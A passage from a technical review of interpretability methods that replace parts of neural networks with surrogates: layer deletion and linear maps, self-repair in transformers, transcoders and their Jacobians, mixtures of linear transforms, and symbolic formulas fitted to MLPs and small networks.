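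Retraining did not fully restore these abilities. Llama scored 79.3% on GSM8K when intact, 0.9% with a run of layers removed, and at best 51.5% after full fine-tuning on GSM8K problems. For Qwen the figures were 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2%. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a published model that has half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and was trained further on about 94 billion tokens. It still had trouble with simple arithmetic, though its makers report better results after several more stages of tuning.

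Depth still matters, but in a more specific way than the 2024 results suggested. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B can considerably change the prediction for the current token but has little effect on predictions for later tokens. Late layers seem mostly to refine the current prediction. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, MathQA, a maths test, is sensitive to layer deletions across a wider range of depths than HellaSwag is. Evidence that a layer can be replaced safely therefore applies only to the tasks tested, and a surrogate that looks harmless on web text or MMLU may leave the model unable to do arithmetic.

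### Putting a linear map in the gap

*ReplaceMe* (2025) describes a way to replace several consecutive blocks with one linear map. It first runs the intact model on some sample text and records three vectors at each token:

- m, the output of the last MLP before the gap
- y, the rest of the residual stream at that point
- z, the stream after the last block to be deleted

It then looks for the matrix T that makes y + Tm as close as possible to z, so that the layers before the removed blocks connect to the layers after them. The last step of an MLP is linear, so T can be multiplied into that MLP's weights, and the finished model has the same structure as an ordinary transformer with fewer blocks.

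The map handles each token position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens as the deleted attention layers did. If the model still works, the later layers did not need the information those attention layers moved, at least on the test data.

### Choosing which attention layers to convert

Engineers face a similar choice when they try to reduce the compute needed to run a trained model. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier token, which takes a lot of compute for long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. Converting every layer tends to degrade the model too much, so many projects build a hybrid that keeps full attention in a few layers, and engineers have to choose which ones.

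The simplest rule spaces the full-attention layers evenly, which ignores differences between layers. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead give each layer an importance score after a small amount of training on generic text. This worked better than even spacing and better than more elaborate rules that rely on special diagnostic datasets. They then train the selected model to imitate the original through several stages of distillation, and do some fine-tuning. A poor choice of layers therefore appears to reduce performance in a way that this later training does not repair.

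*Distill-then-Replace* (2026) first trains a linear-attention substitute for each attention layer locally, so all the substitutes can train in parallel. A greedy search then selects which substitutes to use for a particular task.

*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) criticizes layer-by-layer scoring for treating each layer's importance in isolation, and instead chooses the whole set jointly. This could matter when two layers can each do the same job. Replacing either one alone would barely affect the model, so both would get low scores, but replacing both would remove the ability. Testing surrogates one layer at a time can miss the same problem, which appears only when they are installed together.

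### Self-repair

Deletion can also understate how much a layer contributes, because later layers respond to the damage. Researchers call this *self-repair*. A component's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit (the score) of a token, with all other components' outputs held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much the logit changes when we remove the component and let the later layers run on the altered stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

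self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0, and later layers restore 0.7 when we delete it. This can happen in two ways:

| | Component | Later layers that respond | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: intact | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Backup: component deleted | 0 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Erasure: intact | 1.0 | −0.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
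| Erasure: component deleted | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Either way, deleting the component lowers the logit by only 0.3, and self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. With backup, a later layer takes over part of the component's work, so 0.3 leaves out most of what the component does in the intact model. With erasure, the later layer was already cancelling most of the component's output and now has nothing to cancel, so 0.3 is arguably a fair measure of the component's net influence.

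In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. Some researchers had attributed self-repair to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

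Rushing and Nanda found that models also self-repair on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the deletion. Part of the repair comes from normalization rather than backup. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so this division amplifies everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this amplification made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

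They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. Instead of deleting a component, they weakened its signal in steps and measured how later parts of the model responded. They describe a later part's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal, 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. Both cases in the table fit this formula with γ = −0.7. For backup, "own" is 0.7, and for erasure it is 0. On this view, nothing switches on after a deletion, because the later part was pushing against the signal all along. Across four models, 68 of the 81 later parts they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. The formula also predicted responses at strengths they had not used to fit it. However, they chose these parts for their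 links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that even in undamaged models, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's. This held in five of seven model families, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Scaling up one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. A surrogate for a single layer may therefore use much of its capacity to reproduce content that the next layer removes. If the surrogate replaces both layers, it only has to match what remains.

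Repair also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence. They removed heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 from Pythia models of different sizes. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the whole loss, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 of the 0.5 reached the output. Larger models repaired less of the same damage here, although Gromov and colleagues found that larger models can often spare a larger share of their layers.

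In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept ten heads of the smallest model in place but stored their weights very coarsely, which in effect made them poor surrogates for the originals. The heads lost 1.70 of direct effect, but the output fell by only 0.54, so someone who looked only at the output would have thought the surrogates were much better than they were.

### Telling a good surrogate from an easy layer

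A small loss after replacing a layer can mean that the surrogate is good, that the layer hardly matters, or that later layers repaired the damage. The first check is to put something simpler in the same place and compare the losses:

| Replacement | What it preserves | What it means if the surrogate does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | The stream that bypasses the layer | The surrogate adds nothing useful |
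| The layer's mean output | Whatever the layer adds on every input | The surrogate carries no useful information about the particular input |
| The best-fitting linear map | Whatever a linear function of the layer's input can predict | The surrogate's features or formulas add nothing to a linear fit |

Deleting a component by setting its output to zero is a weak baseline, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Using the mean output instead keeps activations closer to their usual range and, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), removes only the information that varies between inputs. A stricter baseline, included in the comparisons in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), replaces the mean with the best constant. The choice of baseline can greatly change a result. In one test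 in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a small circuit preserved 33% of a model's predictions when everything outside it was set to zero, but only 5% when everything outside it was set to its mean.

Comparing a surrogate with deletion also corrects for some kinds of repair by later layers. In the example above, deleting the component lowers the logit by only 0.3 because later layers restore 70% of its missing direct effect. Suppose a surrogate reproduces half of that direct effect and later layers restore 70% of the rest. The logit then falls by 0.15, which is small but still half the drop from deletion, so the surrogate has recovered only half of the component's effect. This correction works only if repair is proportional to the damage, as Ahmad and colleagues' formula implies.

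None of the three baselines can distinguish an unimportant layer from one whose removal later layers compensate for, because deleting either does little damage. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure the layer's direct effect as well, or stop later components from responding. Gupta and colleagues did both in the 410-million-parameter model. Removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.80 slightly improved the output. When they held the main backup and suppression heads at their original outputs, the same removal worsened it by 0.73.

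A single-layer test can miss the backups themselves in the same way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. They ranked near the bottom by the damage from removing each head alone, but near the top by how much each head's importance grew after removing the three heads that these eight back up.

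## Replacing one MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through sparse features, which people can study one at a time. It can match the MLP more closely than a linear map, which can reproduce only part of what the MLP does because MLPs are nonlinear.

### Why the cut runs from input to output

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations at a single point in a network. SAEs before and after an MLP can describe its input and output, but a researcher still has to work through the original neurons to learn how the input features produce the output features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this is hard because a typical SAE feature combines a large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

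Researchers can test a connection on one input by changing the earlier feature and watching the later one. Suppose this shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP helps activate some feature after it. The test doesn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature helps activate it on other inputs. Averaging over many inputs hides how much the connection matters on any particular one.

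When the segment being replaced spans the MLP from input to output, it includes the nonlinear step, which the surrogate can swap for something simpler.

### Equations and loss

The transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues use has one hidden layer:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input vector at one token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an *encoder vector* (a row of W_enc) and a *decoder vector* (a column of W_dec). The feature's activation is the dot product of x with its encoder vector, plus a constant, passed through ReLU. As in an SAE, the activations weight the decoder vectors in the output.

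Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The second term is the sum of the feature activations. It stands in for L0, the number of active features, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse fit. This is local training. An SAE's loss is the same except that its target is x.

### Fixed weights between features

Take feature i in the transcoder for one layer and feature j in the transcoder for a later layer. Call i's decoder vector dᵢ and j's encoder vector eⱼ. When feature j is active, its activation is eⱼ · x′ plus a constant, where x′ is the vector that the later MLP reads. Leaving normalization aside, x′ is the sum of everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream. One term in this sum is the earlier MLP's output, which is approximately the sum of zᵢdᵢ over all the features in its transcoder. Feature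 i therefore directly contributes

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to feature j at the same token. The dot product is a fixed weight that depends only on the two transcoders, and zᵢ is an activation that depends on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to feature j. On an input where feature i is silent it adds nothing, but the weight is still 0.5. With SAEs on either side of the original MLP there is no such fixed number, because the MLP's response to a change in its input varies from one input to the next.

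Dunefsky and colleagues extend the formula to features at different tokens, which affect each other through attention heads. They treat the attention pattern as given, so their method can trace what information a head moves but not why the head attends to particular tokens.

They also take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding in the vocabulary, to see which tokens activate the feature most directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames. In a blind test of the whole method, they tried to work out what a layer 8 feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. They traced its connections back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening parentheses. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the examples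 that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

It is easy to read too much into fixed weights. There are many more features than dimensions, so the feature vectors cannot all be at right angles, and many pairs of features have a nonzero weight without any meaningful link. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues note in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that this interference makes raw weights between transcoder features hard to interpret. The weights are also part of the transcoders, not the original MLP, so they support a general claim about the MLP only if the transcoder imitates it well on all the inputs the claim covers.

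### Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced one MLP at a time, which Bushnaq and colleagues call the single-layer protocol, and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At the same sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, they chose the learning rate by testing it on transcoders, then used it for both.

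To compare interpretability, they mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random features from an SAE on the MLP's input, all from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and rated them without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features.

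*Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports the opposite result for fidelity. Its transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs did at the same sparsity. The possible reasons it lists include that transcoders cope less well with larger models or with Gemma 2's gated MLPs, that newer training methods help SAEs more, and that one of the two projects had a bug in its code. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that published comparisons still disagree about which method is better, and that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the alternative. Because transcoders have no reliable advantage in loss, the better reason to choose one is that it models the MLP's computation.

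### The "greater-than" circuit

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 37. Earlier research found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this and studied its individual neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same behavior with a transcoder, using all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17".

They ranked the transcoder's features, and separately the MLP's neurons, by how much their activations varied across the prompts, then kept the top k of each and set the rest to zero. They scored the model by how much more probability it gave to years after the starting year than to other years. When k was below 24, the model scored higher with transcoder features than with neurons. Each of the most variable features responded to starting years in a certain range and raised the scores of the years that follow. The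 strongest fixed weights into such features through an attention head in layer 9 came from features for two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

Adding the 24th feature made the score drop sharply. This feature raised all two-digit numbers by about the same amount, which does not help pick out later years. Even the full transcoder scored below the original model. The few features for ranges of years are a plausible simplified account of the MLP, but the transcoder misses some of the MLP's ability to compare years.

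### Skip transcoders

Sparsity limits how well a transcoder can imitate an MLP. When 32 features are active, small changes in the input can move the output in at most 32 directions, while the original MLP usually responds in many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a linear term that is always active:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

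TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, which fixes the sparsity without a penalty. The *skip connection* W_skip x handles any roughly linear part of the MLP, so the features can specialise in the rest. Training starts with W₂ and W_skip at zero and b₂ at the MLP's mean output, so the transcoder initially outputs that mean for every input.

The table compares skip transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs, each with 32 active features. Fuzzing and detection are the automated interpretability scores described earlier, in per cent. The last two columns give the percentage increase in the model's loss.

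| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 79.4 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 1.60 | 0.53 |

For Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues also tested an ordinary transcoder. It scored nearly as high as the skip transcoder (85.4 for fuzzing and 78.7 for detection), but it raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. Most of the gain in interpretability therefore came from modelling the MLP's computation instead of its output, and the gain in fidelity came from the skip connection.

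The Gemma result may overstate the advantage of transcoders over SAEs, because the Gemma SAEs may have been a weak baseline. At the four layers tested, they explained only 16.5–21.6% of the variance, which is surprisingly little for models that only reconstruct their input.

The skip connection also leaves a gap in the explanation, because it is a dense matrix that Paulo and colleagues did not try to interpret. The interpretability scores cover only the features, yet a low loss could be due mostly to the matrix. Fitting a linear map alone would show how much the features add, and Paulo and colleagues suggest a comparison of this kind as future work. Skip transcoders have since become a standard tool. Google released them for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

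### Fidelity at different layers

Some MLPs are much easier to imitate than others. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders explained 99.9% of the variance at the first layer and 85–90% at the later layers they tested. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 94% and 76–84%.

Middle layers appear to be the hardest for a transcoder to fit. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, with an average of 10 active features per layer. The share of variance left unexplained was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15–19 and under 4% in the last layer. These were cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also help to predict the outputs of later MLPs, so separate transcoders may do worse in the late layers. Deleting a middle layer often does little damage to text prediction, so a small increase in loss after replacing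 an MLP is weaker evidence of a good fit there than in other layers.

The share of variance explained does not always predict the effect on loss. In Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoders explained 67% of the variance at layer 10 and 82% at layer 18, but raised the loss by 0.5% at both. The layers after layer 10 may have compensated for the larger error there, or they may not have used the missing part of the output.

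The pattern extends beyond language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that in an image generator, transcoders had consistently lower error on the MLPs that process the text prompt than on those that process the image. It attributes this to the text MLPs changing their input less. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), every transcoder and every sparse surrogate for an attention layer explained more than 60% of the variance.

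### A transcoder that memorises

However well a transcoder fits, it may not use the MLP's own method, as in Olah's toy example of a transcoder that memorises a repeated data point. The original layer in that example computes absolute values with two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, the transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. When the training data also repeats the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder gains a feature that adds

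p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output. The ordinary features for the first three inputs shift so that they stay silent on p.

According to Olah, the memorising feature appears only if the point recurs in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparsity. Without that reward, the shortcut would have no benefit. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether the feature appeared, so a stronger penalty can make up for less repetition.

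Transcoders for language models meet the second condition by design, and web text contains many repeated passages. But language models probably memorise some of these passages too, and a transcoder feature that memorises one of those would be faithful. Inspecting the feature alone cannot show whether the language model has also memorised the passage.

Olah's comparison with sorting algorithms suggests that having to match the network's true activations after every nonlinear step limits how far a transcoder can diverge. The toy transcoder still diverges because it only has to match the layer's outputs on the training data. It has spare features, and both methods give the same result on p.

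The transcoder differs from the original layer near p because each of its first three outputs depends on all three inputs, not just its own. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and no other feature responds. At p, the dot product p · x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and the first three outputs are 1, 1, 1, matching the original layer. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original layer gives 0.9, 1, 1. The dot product falls to 2.9, so the transcoder gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9.

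### Jacobian matching

The *Jacobian* is the matrix whose entries are the rates at which each output changes with each input. At p, the original layer's Jacobian for the first three inputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones in all nine entries.

Olah proposes to train transcoders with an added penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

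‖J_MLP(x) − J_TC(x)‖²

For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum of terms built from the input and output weights of the active neurons. Comparing Jacobians therefore compares weights while ignoring irrelevant differences, such as the order of the neurons. Computing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so the method multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results. On average, this gives the same penalty as comparing the full matrices, up to a constant factor.

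In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features for the repeated point remained slightly distorted. Olah does not present it as the ideal solution and describes two weaknesses:

- **Cheating.** The transcoder can add features with large weights and very negative constants. These are barely active, so they cost little under the sparsity penalty, but they have a large effect on the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty closer to a true count of active features reduces this problem.
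- **Superposition.** A perfect match may be undesirable. If the original MLP spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, activating it produces one large component in the Jacobian and about nine small ones that belong to the other concepts. A transcoder that copied these would be copying interference.

### Jacobians in real transcoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the MLPs they replace. Cosine similarity is 1 when two matrices are the same up to scale and 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.58 for the two three-by-three matrices in the toy example, and was about 0.3 for the transcoder and MLP at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

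Sparsity alone does not explain this low score. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the original MLP with only its most active neurons kept, as many as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, this pruned MLP scored 0.1–0.2 higher than the transcoder.

Almost all the transcoder's agreement came from *neuron features*, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match a single neuron in the original MLP. On their own, these features scored as high as the whole transcoder, while the others reached only about 0.05. Neuron features are common in late layers. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of the features but 64% of all activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 83%.

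Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder. With a million, about 22,000 did, and roughly half of these were neuron features. With another training method and 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared. This is far more than the 13,000 neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest.

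They also found that a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee more accurate predictions. When they kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction to the MLP's output, the reconstruction error was higher than with a transcoder, but the predictions were closer to the original model's. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they trained the correction partly on the predictions themselves, whereas ordinary transcoders are trained only on reconstruction.

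Transcoders do find some things that single neurons miss. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health". The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair 76% of the time, but this almost never happened for neurons. In another case, the model represented "red" with three neurons that each had several meanings, and transcoder features combined a few neurons into a cleaner signal. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts separately. Their faithfulness test covers only very small changes to the input, so it does not show how the transcoders respond to larger interventions.

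### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Every transcoder feature writes in one fixed direction, so the transcoder may need a huge number of features to cover a simple operation. In Lindsey and colleagues' example of addition, the transcoders had separate features for facts such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, as in a lookup table. Other research, however, suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and can add them with simple transformations.

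They therefore propose a different surrogate for the same cut, the *sparse mixture of linear transforms* (MOLT):

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The factor φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) works like a feature's activation and is zero for most transforms on any given input. An active transform applies its own matrix UₜVₜ to x, so the vector it outputs depends on x. To save parameters, each matrix has low rank, meaning its output can vary in only a limited number of directions. The best mix tested had ranks from 32 to 512, with twice as many transforms each time the rank halved.

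On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error at the same L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders stopped improving at the largest sizes, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning might explain this. On a different, 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians matched the original MLP's substantially better than the transcoders' did. This agreement declined as transcoders got larger but was more stable for MOLTs.

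L0 understates the complexity of MOLTs, however, because one active transform of rank 512 can do much more than one active feature, and a person has to understand all of it. Lindsey and colleagues found the conditions that activate transforms about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. One transform, for instance, responds to Spanish text. It was harder to describe what a transform does to its input. They had to train SAEs before and after the MLP to get the features that the transforms connect, and some of the results seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that maps a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

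*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes a closely related surrogate, the mixture of decoders, and argues that sparse MLPs such as transcoders reconstruct the original MLP too poorly to be of much use as replacements. The mixture of decoders keeps its matrices at full rank and saves parameters by sharing them between transforms. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles, but had not yet compared the two designs.

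## Replacing a segment with formulas, sentences or symbolic structures

A transcoder makes an MLP easier to study, but someone still has to work out what the transcoder's thousands of features respond to. Some researchers instead use surrogates that a person can read directly, such as a short program, an equation or an English sentence. These are much less flexible than a transcoder, so they tend to fit worse, and how much worse depends heavily on where the network is cut.

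### Curve detectors written by hand

An early example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons respond to curves, each at its own orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the weights leading to these neurons, worked out how the network builds curves from lines and edges, and then wrote their own version from scratch. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes this version as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, in which a small Python program sets the weights. The program can be small because many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another.

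The hand-written neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations. Nobody had fitted them to the original activations, so the match is unlikely to come from the kind of shortcut a trained surrogate can learn. But synthetic curves are a narrow test, and the hand-written neurons worked less well on colours and textures. The comparison also covers only the neurons' responses, not how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the substitutes in place.

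*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions whether these neurons were the right segment to copy. It reports that they cover the possible orientations coarsely and leave gaps, whereas a single group of jointly active features covers all orientations as one connected region. If so, the neurons are fragments of a larger representation, and replacing them with even a perfect copy would split that representation.

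### Formulas for small blocks

Symbolic regression automates part of this work by searching for an equation that fits a set of inputs and outputs. PySR, a popular tool for it, keeps populations of candidate equations, mutates and recombines them, and records the best one at each level of complexity. Complexity is roughly the number of variables, constants and operations in the equation. To choose among the recorded equations, PySR gives each one a score:

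score = −log(loss / loss of the next simpler equation) / added complexity

Suppose two extra symbols cut the loss from 1.0 to 0.1, and four more cut it to 0.08. The first step scores 1.15 and the second 0.06, so PySR picks the equation with a loss of 0.1.

The search becomes much harder as the number of input variables grows, so it helps to cut around a function with few inputs. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, demonstrate this with graph neural networks that predict the motion of particles. One block, b, computes the effect of one particle on another, and a second block, a, turns the sum of these effects into a prediction:

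prediction = a(Σ b(particle, neighbour))

If each of two blocks has 1,000 candidate formulas, searching over the whole expression means considering a million combinations, while searching for each block separately means considering only 2,000 candidates. By cutting around b, Tan and colleagues recovered the correct force law in all four systems they tried, while symbolic regression on the raw data failed.

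This worked because the network's design and training confined the pairwise force to one block. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without such constraints may spread one relationship over several components, so a formula for any one of them would describe only part of the relationship.

Small blocks can also be converted one after another until no neural parts remain. Marouani, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *From GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Delay Prediction*, did this with a graph network that predicts delays in computer networks. They first redesigned it, replacing its MLPs with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build functions out of adjustable curves. The redesigned model describes each flow of traffic with 8 numbers and each link with only 2, so every formula has few variables. They then converted its ten blocks in order:

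1. Keep the formulas already found for earlier blocks, and leave later blocks neural.
2. Search for formulas that reproduce the current block's output.
3. Test each candidate inside the full model, keep the best, and move to the next block.

Testing candidate formulas in place shows whether later blocks still work despite a formula's errors, which a local fit alone does not show. The finished model has 267 constants instead of 20,094 trained parameters. Mean squared error rose from 40.8 to 54.9, and explained variance fell from 87.3% to 82.9%.

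Most of the accuracy loss came from converting the last blocks. Marouani and colleagues conclude that these blocks matter most for accuracy and suggest leaving them neural. However, the order of conversion may explain part of the loss, since the last formulas also received the errors of all the earlier ones. Converting the last block alone would separate the two effects.

It is unclear how the redesign itself affected accuracy. The original graph network had a lower squared error (38.6) than the redesigned one but also explained less variance (81.1%). These two comparisons contradict each other if the figures were calculated on the same test data with the usual definitions.

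### Formulas for a language model's MLPs

An MLP in a language model has far too many inputs for symbolic regression. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. Tan and colleagues therefore compressed both sides with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. For each MLP, they:

1. recorded inputs and outputs on Wikipedia text
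2. reduced each input to 32 components and each output to 8
3. searched for eight formulas, one for each output component, with the 32 input components as variables
4. converted the eight results back into a full-sized output

To separate the two sources of damage, they also ran a control that compressed the input and output the same way but kept the original MLP in between. The table gives the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) when they changed one MLP at a time. The intact model's perplexity was about 10.6.

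| Layer | Compression only | With formulas | Layer | Compression only | With formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.59 | 106.66 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 4.81 | 1981.70 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 16 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 17 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 21 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
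| 8 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 22 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 23 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 24 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 25 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 26 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 27 | 5.89 | 6.32 |

From layer 2 onwards, the formulas raised perplexity barely more than compression alone did, and in half of the 28 layers they gave slightly lower perplexity than compression alone. In layer 1, however, compression raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by almost 2,000. The search fitted the formulas to only 6,000 sampled tokens and could use functions such as 1/x and exp(x), so the formulas may have returned extreme values on inputs outside the sample.

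The small increases in the middle layers look less impressive next to deletion. Tan and colleagues ranked the MLPs by how little damage their formulas did, then replaced them cumulatively in that order:

| MLPs replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Replacing the first MLP with formulas did about four-fifths as much damage as deleting it. Some of the improvement over deletion may come from a constant, because reversing the compression adds back the MLP's average output. Comparing the formulas with the average output alone, or with a linear map on the same 32 components, would show how much they contribute.

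Tan and colleagues conclude that compression is the main bottleneck. This fits the single-layer results, but with ten MLPs replaced, compression alone did three times as much damage as the formulas. The compression-only control therefore measures both the information lost to compression and the errors the original MLPs make on compressed, out-of-distribution inputs.

Another limitation is that the formulas' variables are principal components, which need not correspond to any concept, so a reader can follow the algebra without learning what the MLP does. Tan and colleagues present the replacement mainly as a way to run models faster. Replacing four MLPs raised the model's speed by 9.8% and cut its memory use by 10.7%.

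### Formulas for a whole network

A cut around the whole network can give the formula variables that people understand. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. Instead of x₀x₁, PySR chose

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

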